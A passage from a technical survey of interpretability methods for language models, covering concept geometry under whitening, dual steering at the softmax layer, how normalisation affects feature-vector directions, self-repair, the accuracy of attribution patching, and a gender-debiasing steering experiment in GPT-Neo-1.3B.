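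The steering test gives less independent support for orthogonality than it seems to. The logits are a linear function of the final activation, so steering along the gender direction changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by exactly the causal inner product between that direction and the difference of the two word vectors. If the inner product is close to zero, the log-odds can't change much.

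The method is also limited by its reliance on word pairs. Nguyen and Leng point out that no pair of tokens stands for truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. They estimate directions from differences between activations instead.

### Would whitening make any concepts orthogonal?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that we can learn little about the model from the near-orthogonality. They start with a case that doesn't occur in practice, where the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever they were before. For example, they split a vocabulary of six letters into two invented categories of three letters each, "bleggs" and "rubes". These categories,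 and further made-up divisions within them, satisfy all the orthogonality relations that real concepts should.

Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal. But random directions are already nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, with typical cosines of about 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B. Golechha and colleagues conclude that we should expect near-orthogonality by default.

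They tested this mainly against a follow-up paper by Park and others, which reports similar geometry for categories and hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. Using the same code, they found the same pattern in three cases where it shouldn't mean anything, or shouldn't occur:

- Words for joy were spread around zero along the direction for sadness, although we would expect opposites to have negative values.
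- Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also looked orthogonal.
- Animal categories showed the same geometry when random vectors replaced the trained unembedding matrix.

The last two results are strong evidence that orthogonality after whitening can't show that a model has learned to separate two concepts. The first result is a bigger problem for the follow-up, which gives each emotion its own direction, than for the 2023 account, which treats sadness⇒joy as a single direction with the two emotions at opposite ends.

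The objection doesn't apply equally to everything Park and colleagues found, because whitening and high dimension can't explain why the word pairs for each of 26 concepts share a direction. If whitening made all word vectors orthogonal, "queen" minus "king" would also be orthogonal to "woman" minus "man". The shared direction is also why adding the steering vector raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king".

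The overlaps between related concepts are harder to interpret. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering the objection in *When Language Representations Interact*. They accepted that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality, so they looked at which pairs of concepts depart from it. They used the causal inner product to study 28 contrasts between eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Contrasts that didn't share a language were mostly close to orthogonal, and the departures followed known relationships between languages. For example, the direction for Italian⇒Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text.

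However, some overlap would appear even with random word vectors, because related concepts often share words. If the vectors for "add", "adding" and "added" are orthogonal and equally long, the differences "adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "add". The verb concepts in Park and colleagues' test share words in this way, and contrasts such as English⇒French and English⇒German can too. One could measure how much of the overlap comes from shared words by repeating the analysis with the same word lists but random unembedding vectors.

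Marinov and colleagues also tried steering between languages. Adding the vectors shifted the log-odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

### Steering at the softmax layer

The causal inner product gives one steering vector per concept, regardless of context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the right direction depends on what the model is currently predicting. They also object to judging steering by logit differences, since these can hide changes in the probabilities.

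They start from what they call a "type mismatch". A linear probe β is a functional on activations, so adding it to an activation λ combines two different kinds of object. They call this common practice Euclidean steering. As an alternative, they describe each activation by a second set of coordinates,

φ(λ) = Σ P(y) γ(y),

which is the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for the words. Unembedding vectors act as functionals on activations, so φ(λ) is the same kind of object as the probe and we can add them. Dual steering looks for an activation λ_t with

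φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ,

where λ_0 is the original activation and t sets the strength.

The earlier toy model with the tokens "she", "he" and "they" shows the difference. The probe is the model's feature vector for "she" minus "he", (1, −2). We start at the activation (0, 1) and steer until "she" and "he" are equally likely.

| | Activation | P(she) | P(he) | P(they) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
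| Euclidean steering | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Dual steering | (0.72, 0.36) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Euclidean steering makes "they" more likely, even though "they" is irrelevant to the choice between "she" and "he". Dual steering moves probability from "he" to "she" and leaves "they" unchanged, because adding a multiple of "she" minus "he" to the average is the same as giving "she" more weight and "he" less. A real model has far more words than dimensions, so the average no longer determines every probability and the result isn't exact.

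A theorem about the whole output distribution still holds. Among all activations where the probe has a chosen reading, dual steering leads to the one that minimizes the KL divergence from the original output distribution to the new one, if such a minimizer exists. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of this divergence is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). At the minimum, the gradient can't have any component along directions that keep the reading fixed, so it must be a multiple of β.

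A second part of the theorem limits the side effects of dual steering. It assumes that the probe determines the probability of the concept exactly, and that the concept splits every word pair in the same proportion. For example, if the model gives "mother" 70% of the combined probability of "mother" and "father", it must also give "aunt" 70% of the combined probability of "aunt" and "uncle". Under these assumptions, dual steering changes the combined probabilities of the pairs, and the probabilities of all neutral words, as little as possible.

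For a small step, dual steering moves the activation by a multiple of

Cov(γ | λ)^(−1) β.

This has the same form as Park, Choe and Veitch's causal inner product, but the covariance weights each word by its current probability instead of weighting all words equally. The direction therefore depends on the context, and it also changes along the path as the probabilities change.

The formula fails when the model is nearly certain. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the weighted covariance contains almost no variation in gender, and no small step can change φ in the direction of the probe. Park, Nief and colleagues fix this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance before inverting it, then taking many short steps. The result again depends somewhat on coordinates, and where the added term dominates, the step is close to Euclidean steering.

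The experiments tested the method on verb forms and English⇒French in Gemma-3-4B, and on colours, shapes and objects in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Both kinds of steering raised the probability of the target concept to nearly 1, but dual steering did better on three measures of side effects: the total probability of the word or image pairs, the KL divergence for everything apart from the concept, and changes in ranking.

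In one example, the text ends with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim is to change verbs to the third person. Euclidean steering gave a lot of probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In another example, with the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top match.

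The advantage was smaller when the direction was a difference between average activations. Adding that vector directly often kept the pairs' total probability stable and the KL divergence low, although the ranking of other words could still shift. We would expect this from the distinction between filters and patterns, because a difference between activations is already a displacement.

The assumptions behind the second part of the theorem don't hold exactly. At the same probe reading, steered activations typically gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones did, so the reading alone doesn't determine the probability. The experiments compare dual steering only with Euclidean steering, so they don't show how much it improves on steering along the fixed direction from the causal inner product.

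Most steering happens in a model's middle layers. Neither method directly applies there, because the activation doesn't determine the output through a single softmax. Park, Nief and colleagues leave these layers to future work. The feature vectors of observable propagation also belong mostly to these layers, as do the J-lens vectors that researchers use for both reading and writing. To steer with such a vector, a researcher can convert it into a pattern using the covariance of activations at that layer, or add it as it is and measure what else changes.

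## Does normalisation change a feature's direction?

A feature vector traced back from the logits to the input of an attention head passes through at least two normalisation steps, one before the unembedding and one before the head. These steps aren't linear, so they could change the vector's direction differently for each input. A comparison between two tasks would then hold only for the input we chose. Dunefsky and Cohan argue that in high dimensions, normalisation mostly changes the vector's length and hardly changes its direction.

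### The gradient of LayerNorm

Let **1** be the vector of d ones. Subtracting the average from the entries of an activation x is the same as multiplying x by the matrix P = I − **11**^T/d, which removes the part of x along **1** and keeps the rest. The standard deviation of the entries is ‖Px‖/√d, so

LayerNorm(x) = √d W Px/‖Px‖ + b,

where W is a diagonal matrix of learned weights and b holds the learned constants. We can set √d, W and b aside for now and study f(x) = n·Px/‖Px‖, where n is the feature vector after the normalisation step.

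Write p for Px. A small change δ in p changes n·p by n·δ and the length of p by p·δ/‖p‖. By the quotient rule, f changes by

n·δ/‖p‖ − (n·p)(p·δ)/‖p‖³ = (Qn)·δ/‖p‖, where Q = I − pp^T/‖p‖².

Since δ is P times the change in x, the gradient of f is

PQn/‖Px‖.

Q removes the part of n along p, and P removes the part along **1**. The entries of p add up to zero, so p is perpendicular to **1**.

For example, if x = (3, 1, −1), then p = (2, 0, −2). For n = (1, 0, 0), Q gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and P turns this into (0.17, −0.33, 0.17), whose cosine with n is only 0.41. In three dimensions, removing two directions leaves one, so every gradient at this x lies along (1, −2, 1). In the 2,048 dimensions of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the same two projections leave 2,046 dimensions untouched.

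### Theorem 1 and the measured angles

**Theorem 1.** Let θ be the angle between n and the gradient of n·LayerNorm(x), without the learned weights. If the entries of n are independent standard normal variables and d ≥ 8, then

E[θ] < 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

The proof bounds the effect of each projection separately. Removing the direction v from n turns n by an angle whose sine is |cos φ|, where φ is the angle between n and v. For a random n, cos² φ averages 1/d. Dunefsky and Cohan turn this average into a bound on the average angle by using a tangent line that lies above the curve relating the two. This step requires d ≥ 8. The second projection acts on a vector that is random in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, so the corresponding average is 1/(d − 1). The total angle is at most the sum of the two angles, which gives the bound its factor of 2.

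We can get a tighter bound by treating the two projections together. They remove perpendicular directions, so on average they remove 2/d of the squared length of n, and the tangent argument then gives a bound of arcsin √(2/d) for d ≥ 13. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so only one projection remains. Dunefsky and Cohan point out that n can then be any fixed vector, as long as the activation points in a random direction.

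| Normalisation | Bound on the average angle | In 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, Theorem 1 | 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1)) | 0.044 radians (2.5°) |
| LayerNorm, projections combined | arcsin √(2/d) | 0.031 radians (1.8°) |
| RMSNorm | arccos √(1 − 1/d) | 0.022 radians (1.3°) |

Dunefsky and Cohan's appendix also gives a bound of 0.0442 radians for Theorem 1, but says that the model has 512 dimensions. With 512 dimensions, the bound would be 0.088 radians.

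They then took the feature vectors from their three comparisons with trained vectors and computed each one twice, once by differentiating through LayerNorm and once by ignoring it.

| Task | Cosine between the two versions | Angle in radians |
|---|---|---|
| "she" or "he" | 0.99779 | 0.0664 |
| Python or C | 0.99936 | 0.0358 |
| "Democrat" or "Republican" | 0.99900 | 0.0447 |

Two of these angles are above 0.044, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only the average over random vectors for a single LayerNorm. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that the pronoun angle is the largest because its path goes through several LayerNorms. A rough calculation supports this. The pronoun path has three heads and so four normalisation steps, while the other two paths have one head and two steps. If each step turned the vector by 0.031 radians in a direction unrelated to the other turns, and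 the weight matrices in between didn't change the size of the turn, the total would be about 0.063 radians for the pronoun path and 0.044 for the other two.

The learned weights W could also turn the vector if some entries were much larger than others. Across the LayerNorms of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the variance of the weights averaged 0.0078. Dunefsky and Cohan call this small because it is at most 0.0714 times the average size of an activation's entries, but it would be more natural to compare it with the average weight. If that average is 1, the weights have a standard deviation of about 9% and turn a typical vector by about 0.09 radians, for a cosine of 0.996. This rotation is still small, though larger than the one the two projections cause.

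The weights needn't cause error in other models either, even where they vary more, because W is the same for every input and we can multiply it into the next layer's matrix. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the same works for subtracting the average and for the learned constants.

### Feature vectors that point along the activation

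Real feature vectors come from trained weights and aren't random. For RMSNorm, let c be the cosine between n and the activation. The cosine between the gradient and n is then √(1 − c²), and the projection shortens the gradient by the same factor.

| c | Cosine between n and the gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (typical for random vectors) | 0.9998 | 1.3° |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 64° |
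| 0.99 | 0.14 | 82° |
| 1 | the gradient is zero | – |

The gradient is zero in the last row because making an activation longer doesn't change its normalised form. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove more generally that, with a final normalisation, the gradient of any differentiable loss computed from the logits has no component along the activation. Since Norm(αh) = Norm(h) for every α > 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to α is zero. This proof leaves out the tiny constant that real models add to prevent division by zero.

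Some alignment is likely in practice. At the last layer, a model can give a token a high logit by producing an activation that points along that token's row of W_U, so the feature vector for a single logit may be well aligned with the activation on inputs where the token is likely. The feature vector for the difference between two logits is less likely to have this problem, because any component the two rows share cancels. Activations in many models also share a large mean, and a feature vector along that mean would be aligned with almost every activation. The measured cosines suggest that neither problem was serious for the three vectors from GPT-Neo-1.3B, but c is easy to check for any new vector.

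A related problem affects every feature vector, aligned or not. The gradient has a dot product of zero with the activation where we compute it. For x = (3, 4) and n = (1, 0), dividing x by its length gives a reading of 3/5 = 0.6, but the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with x is zero. The gradient describes how the reading changes; if we raise the first entry of x by 0.1, it predicts an increase of 0.0128, and the actual increase is 0.0126.

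This happens in high dimensions too, even though the gradient is almost parallel to n. A random n has a cosine of about 0.022 with the activation, so a turn of 0.022 radians is enough to bring the reading to zero. A cosine of 0.999 between two feature vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that they give similar readings on the input used for the gradient. We should leave out Q, which amounts to freezing the divisor, when we want the observable's value on that input, and keep Q when we want the effect of a small change. Dunefsky and Cohan's fast approximation, √d Wn/‖x‖, leaves out both projections.

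### The length of the activation

Feature norms from different layers need a correction because of the factor 1/‖x‖ in this approximation. Dunefsky and Cohan point out that we can ignore this factor when ranking single heads by their direct effect. The normalisation before a head gives every input the same size, and the final normalisation divides all heads' contributions by the same number. But on a longer path, the normalisation before each later head divides the earlier head's contribution by the length of the residual stream at that point.

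A gradient's length also depends on the token's position. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the activation at the first token reaches a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length of activations at other tokens. A gradient taken there would be much shorter than one taken elsewhere, even if both pointed in the same direction.

Models also use the activation's length. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. These neurons have little direct effect on any logit, but they change the activation's length, and the final normalisation then rescales all the logits. If such a neuron makes the activation 25% longer without otherwise affecting the logits, a logit difference of 2 shrinks to 1.6 and the model becomes less confident.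 An analysis that ignores normalisation would miss this effect.

### Self-repair through normalisation

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablation, replacing its output with zero, an average or the output from an unrelated text. This often changes the logits by less than the component's direct contribution to them, because later parts of the network compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this self-repair for individual attention heads and found that normalisation causes part of it.

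Suppose we ablate a head in the last layer, so that only the final normalisation comes after it. Let z be the original logit of the correct token and D the change in the head's direct contribution. If the divisor changes from S to S′, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) z + (S/S′) D.

If the head's output points partly along the rest of the residual stream, removing that output shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and the normalisation amplifies what remains. With z = 15, D = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

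Rushing and Nanda looked at one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens. It shrank on 99% when they replaced the output with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

They estimate that, across several models, LayerNorm repairs an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because individual tokens gave extreme values, so they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, including 0.3 from LayerNorm, then LayerNorm restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

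Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, both with the divisor frozen and by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average discrepancy between the two results was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

These errors should usually be smaller for observables that compare two tokens. The formula still holds if z is a logit difference and D is the change in the head's contribution to it, but z is then often much smaller. With a difference of 2 instead of a logit of 15, the result is 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47, which is close to the head's contribution of −0.5.

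In two later experiments, normalisation played a smaller part in self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. Removing the three main heads for this task lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. When Gong and colleagues kept all normalisation divisors at their original values, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much. The growth also distinguished these heads from the others more accurately, with the AUC rising from 0.941 to 0.983.

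Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, altered one or two neurons that carry much of the true-or-false verdict in four instruction-tuned models. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The earlier estimate could still hold, because they measured a difference between answers instead of a single logit, and changing one or two neurons probably affects the activation's length less than removing a whole head.

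### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

Removing normalisation is a more direct way to find out how much a model needs it. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, the average standard deviation across tokens, which makes the step affine. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each one, with an extra penalty that kept the standard deviations similar across tokens.

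Kanavalau and colleagues later replaced all the LayerNorms together, gradually blending each from the normal version to a fixed one. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better) on OpenWebText, the data they used for this training.

| Model | Original | Trained further with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm (Baroni and colleagues) | Without LayerNorm (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
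| GPT-2 Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0685 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7715 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6230 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5305 |

The models without LayerNorm do better than the originals only because of the extra training, so they should be compared with models that had the same training but kept LayerNorm. In that comparison, the cross-entropy loss of Baroni and colleagues' models is between 0.014 and 0.067 higher. At the largest gap, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 6% lower. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

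Their GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile. These failures raised its average loss on the dataset from 2.44 to 130.2, although its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Kanavalau and colleagues' version had an average loss of 2.65 on the same dataset.

The final normalisation is the hardest to remove. Once a model ranks the correct token first, it can lower its loss further by making all its logits larger. Without the final normalisation, it could do this by lengthening the activation. To remove it, Kanavalau and colleagues had to add a penalty that keeps the length near a fixed target. They also trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch, phasing out every normalisation step except the last during training. The loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than usual.

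In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that used simpler attention and MLP functions. The loss rose by only 0.0087, though the model was trained for 5,000 extra steps as part of the removal. These experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether much larger models could do without normalisation.

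In a model without LayerNorm, the feature vector for an attention-only path has the same direction and length on every input, and the 49% discrepancy in GPT-2 Small falls to zero. But removing LayerNorm also changes the model, so a feature vector from the new model may not describe the original. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, the activation at the first token was no longer unusually long, and ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The model was also more confident in its predictions, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

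Baroni and colleagues also used these models to test whether normalisation makes gradients unreliable. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Researchers had blamed its errors partly on LayerNorm, because the gradient vanishes in the direction of the activation. But on 480 prompts about choosing between names, the estimates for GPT-2 Small were no more accurate without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps, the attention weights and the MLPs.

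## Can attention and MLP layers be treated as linear on one input?

A feature vector for a path through attention and MLP layers can depend on three assumptions: the attention weights stay fixed, each MLP can be replaced with its tangent (its best linear approximation at a chosen point), and the resulting slope also holds for large changes, such as replacing "Mary" with "John".

These assumptions can fail separately. Fixing the attention weights causes no error on the prompt they come from, but it leaves out the effect of any input change that makes a head attend to a different token. A tangent approximation becomes inaccurate when the input changes enough for the slope to change.

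### What do fixed attention weights leave out?

Fixed attention weights hide why a head attends to a token, which can be the most important step in a task. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option (B). Their graph of the model's computation, which also uses fixed attention weights, traces the answer "B" to features that respond to tokens after "(b)", but does not show how the model chose 1945 over the other years. They then found three features that seem to activate on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They suspect these features affect the answer through the QK circuit.

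The multiple-choice question is a counterexample to Dunefsky and Cohan's defense of their focus on OV circuits. They argue that QK circuits only move information around, and that the information a model uses to predict one token over another is always in the OV circuits. But a head that copies the letter of whichever option it attends to has the same OV circuit whether the answer is "A" or "B". The year determines which letter the head copies by changing the attention weights.

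How well fixed attention weights approximate the model depends on the task and the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that replacing a whole activation with the one from another prompt retained 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so the approximation was good in that case. It was worse for interventions that swap only the part of an activation along a learned direction. Much of their effect outside the intended route ran through the attention weights at the position where the researchers read the model's answer.

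We could instead approximate the attention weights by their tangent, but the softmax makes this unreliable for large changes. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.01. Its slope with respect to the token's attention score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the score rises by 4.6, the tangent predicts a weight of 0.06, but the actual weight is 0.50. In general, a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/α). The tangent also fails when attention is saturated. If the weight is 0.99 and the score falls by 9.2, the tangent predicts 0.90, but the actual weight is 0.01.

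### Where should we take an MLP's gradient?

An MLP can respond strongly to a feature over one range of inputs and hardly at all outside it, where the MLP is saturated and so its gradient is very small. Dunefsky and Cohan warn that the gradient there might even point in the wrong direction for the rest of the range.

For example, suppose an MLP's contribution to "her" minus "him" depends on a single number t, which is −3 at a man's name and 3 at a woman's name. One neuron computes t + 1 and another computes t − 1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The contribution is the first neuron's output minus the second's, minus 1. It equals −1 when t is below −1, t when t is between −1 and 1, and 1 when t is above 1. The actual change from the man's name to the woman's name is therefore 2.

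| Where we take the gradient | Slope | Predicted change from t = −3 to t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At either name | 0 | 0 |
| At t = 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Averaged along the whole line | 1/3 | 2 |

Dunefsky and Cohan take the gradient at a point where the MLP's contribution is zero. To find one, they choose an input where the contribution is negative and another where it is positive, such as prompts with a man's and a woman's name. Because an MLP is continuous, its contribution is zero somewhere on the line between the two activations, and they find such a point with constrained optimisation. In the example, that point is t = 0.

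Unlike the gradients at the two names, the gradient at this point shows which feature the MLP responds to. But it predicts three times the actual change, because the response is steepest here and the linear approximation uses that slope throughout. The direction of such a vector is therefore more reliable than its length.

The choice of zero is also somewhat arbitrary. If we leave out the constant of 1 in the example, the MLP contributes 0 at the man's name and 2 at the woman's name. It separates the names exactly as well as before, but its contribution is never negative, so it never crosses zero. A target halfway between the two contributions would give t = 0 with or without the constant.

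The average slope along the line always gives the exact change between its two ends. Integrated gradients approximates this average by taking the gradient at several points. Taking one gradient at the midpoint requires less computation and is exact if the slope changes at a steady rate. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that midpoint gradients came close to the real effect at the position where the model's answer is read. They would fail in the example above, where the midpoint is also t = 0.

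### How accurate is attribution patching?

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, applies the same first-order estimate to a whole network. It approximates activation patching, which measures a component's effect by replacing its activation a with the activation a + δ from another prompt and rerunning the rest of the model. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching uses one backward pass to compute the gradient g of the output score at every component, then estimates the effect of each replacement as g·δ.

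The gradient g is a list of coefficients, so it can be treated as a feature vector, and g·δ is the difference between its dot products with two activations. Dunefsky and Cohan note the similarity to their method and say their contribution is to study these gradients as feature vectors. Unlike their method, attribution patching covers all paths from a component to the output and linearizes the attention weights instead of fixing them.

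*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last column gives the error after a correction for curvature, applied in five steps.

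| Task | Models | Error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Completing a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

These errors may be larger than they would be for an observable, because the score was the log-probability of the correct token. Log-probability isn't linear in the logits, so the final softmax could add some error. The changes also differed between tasks. The researchers swapped names in the first task and replaced a token with a random one in the other two.

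To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Wang wrote the actual effect as

g·δ + ½ δ^T H δ + a remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The middle term measures how the slope changes along δ. For a score of x² and a change from x = 1 to x = 2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, which add up to the actual change of 3.

The curvature of a neuron's own activation function didn't predict this second term. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, the two had a correlation of 0.04, and a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates much worse. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change. Taking one MLP's gradient at a well-chosen point therefore isn't enough if the layers after it are also nonlinear.

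The full correction worked well for choosing between names. In GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps brought it down to 18%. The correction helped least with facts. Integrated gradients with ten points did no better on facts, leaving an error of 64% in Pythia-410M. Both methods become exact with enough steps, so either the score changes abruptly between the two activations or part of the error has another cause.

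Attribution patching is more reliable for finding important components than for measuring their effects. For GPT-2's choice between names, the top 20 attention heads by attribution patching included 19 of the top 20 by real patching. The missed head, head 11 in layer 4, may matter because it had the seventh-largest real effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

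A later evaluation, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), shows that the errors follow a pattern. It used logit differences as scores and studied models with up to 32 billion parameters. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components had errors of the same sign on a single prompt, and each component's errors tended to be similar across prompts for the same task. Averaging the estimates over many prompts therefore doesn't remove these errors the way it would remove random ones.

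Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to correct the estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, they actually patched 256 neurons per layer and shifted the estimates for all other neurons by the median error in a representative sample of these. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. In another experiment, they learned each attention head's average error from a few prompts and used it to correct the estimates for new ones. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for facts, but raised it by 52% for choosing between names in Qwen2.5-7B. The errors are regular enough to be worth correcting, but we can't assume a correction will carry over without testing it.

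The estimates can also fail entirely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests models that control robots from images and written instructions. In the model π0.5, the effects estimated by attribution patching were not significantly correlated with the real effects (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changes to words that give a direction than for any other type of change, but the real effect of those changes was negative.

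### The debiasing experiment

Dunefsky and Cohan tested what happens when we move an activation a long way along a feature vector. They used the occupation vector for head 6::6, which reads the activation at a person's name, and tried to make GPT-Neo-1.3B treat men's names like women's. They paired 300 prompts containing men's names with 300 containing women's names. If y is the occupation vector scaled to length 1, they added

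y′ = ((x_female − x_male)·y) y

to the activation at the man's name. This gives the man's name exactly the same reading as the woman's name. If the output were a linear function of this reading alone, the two prompts would then have the same score. They also tried adding 2y′.

| Prompt | Mean occupation score | Mean "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | −2.947 | −5.139 |
| Man's name with y′ added | −0.549 | not reported |
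| Man's name with 2y′ added | 4.879 | 4.879 |
| Woman's name | 5.011 | 5.040 |

Adding y′ closed 30% of the gap in occupation scores (2.4 logits), and adding 2y′ closed 98% (7.8 logits). If the response were linear, doubling the displacement would have closed only 60%. The first result alone doesn't show that the response is nonlinear, because the other 70% of the gap could depend on parts of the activation that y doesn't read.

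A gradient taken at the man's name would probably have predicted an even smaller change. If we fit a quadratic through the three scores for men's names, its initial slope is only 0.88 logits per y′. At that slope, y′ would close 11% of the gap and 2y′ would close 22%.

The experiment doesn't show which layers cause the nonlinearity. Adding y′ changes both the keys and the content at the name, so heads may attend to the name more or less than before. Later MLPs may also move out of a saturated range. Repeating the experiment with attention weights frozen at their original values would separate these explanations. Adding a random vector of the same length would also be a useful control, since 2y′ pushes the reading well past its value at a typical woman's name.

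The average also hides variation between pairs. With 2y′, the mean score was only 0.13 logits below the mean for women's names, but individual pairs differed by 1.32 logits on average, some in each direction.

The intervention badly damaged pronoun prediction. Before the intervention, the average logit difference at men's names corresponded to odds of about 170 to 1 in favour of "he" over "she". Adding 2y′ changed the odds to about 130 to 1 in favour of "she". Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that low-compute interventions of this kind will probably make a model worse at tasks that legitimately depend on gender.

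This may overstate the damage from debiasing, because 2y′ replaces the stereotypes for men with those for women instead of making the model neutral. A neutral target might be halfway between the original scores, at about 1.0, which would take a displacement between y′ and 2y′. Dunefsky and Cohan don't report how smaller displacements affect pronouns. Some damage is still likely, because the same vector affects both tasks and a feature vector used as a displacement can change more than the concept it measures.

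### A linear map that is exact on one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes how to write a whole model's computation on one prompt as a linear map. The method relies on many current models having no biases and on each nonlinear step having the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. For example, the Swish function x·sigmoid(x) multiplies the input by sigmoid(x), and an attention head multiplies activations by its attention weights and W_OV. Golden holds every A(x) at its value for the prompt and computes the Jacobian. This "detached Jacobian" has one matrix J_i for each input token, and the model's final activation is the sum of J_i x_i over all the tokens, where x_i is the embedding of token i.

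This sum matches the real activation with a relative error of about 10^−6 in models that include Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the activation at all. The error in the sum is due to rounding. It is about 10^−3 with 16-bit numbers, and Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10^−13 with 64-bit numbers.

However, a linear map that is exact on one input may not predict what happens when that input changes. For example, a gated unit of the kind used in Llama 3 takes two numbers, x_1 and x_2, and outputs Swish(x_1)·x_2. For the input (2, 3), we can compare the coefficients we get by holding different factors fixed.

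| What we hold fixed | Coefficients | Dot product with (2, 3) | Predicted change if x_1 rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x_1), as Golden does | (0, 1.76) | 5.28 | 0 |
| sigmoid(x_1) and x_2 | (2.64, 0) | 5.28 | 0.26 |
| Nothing (ordinary gradient) | (3.27, 1.76) | 11.83 | 0.33 |
| Actual values | | 5.28 | 0.33 |

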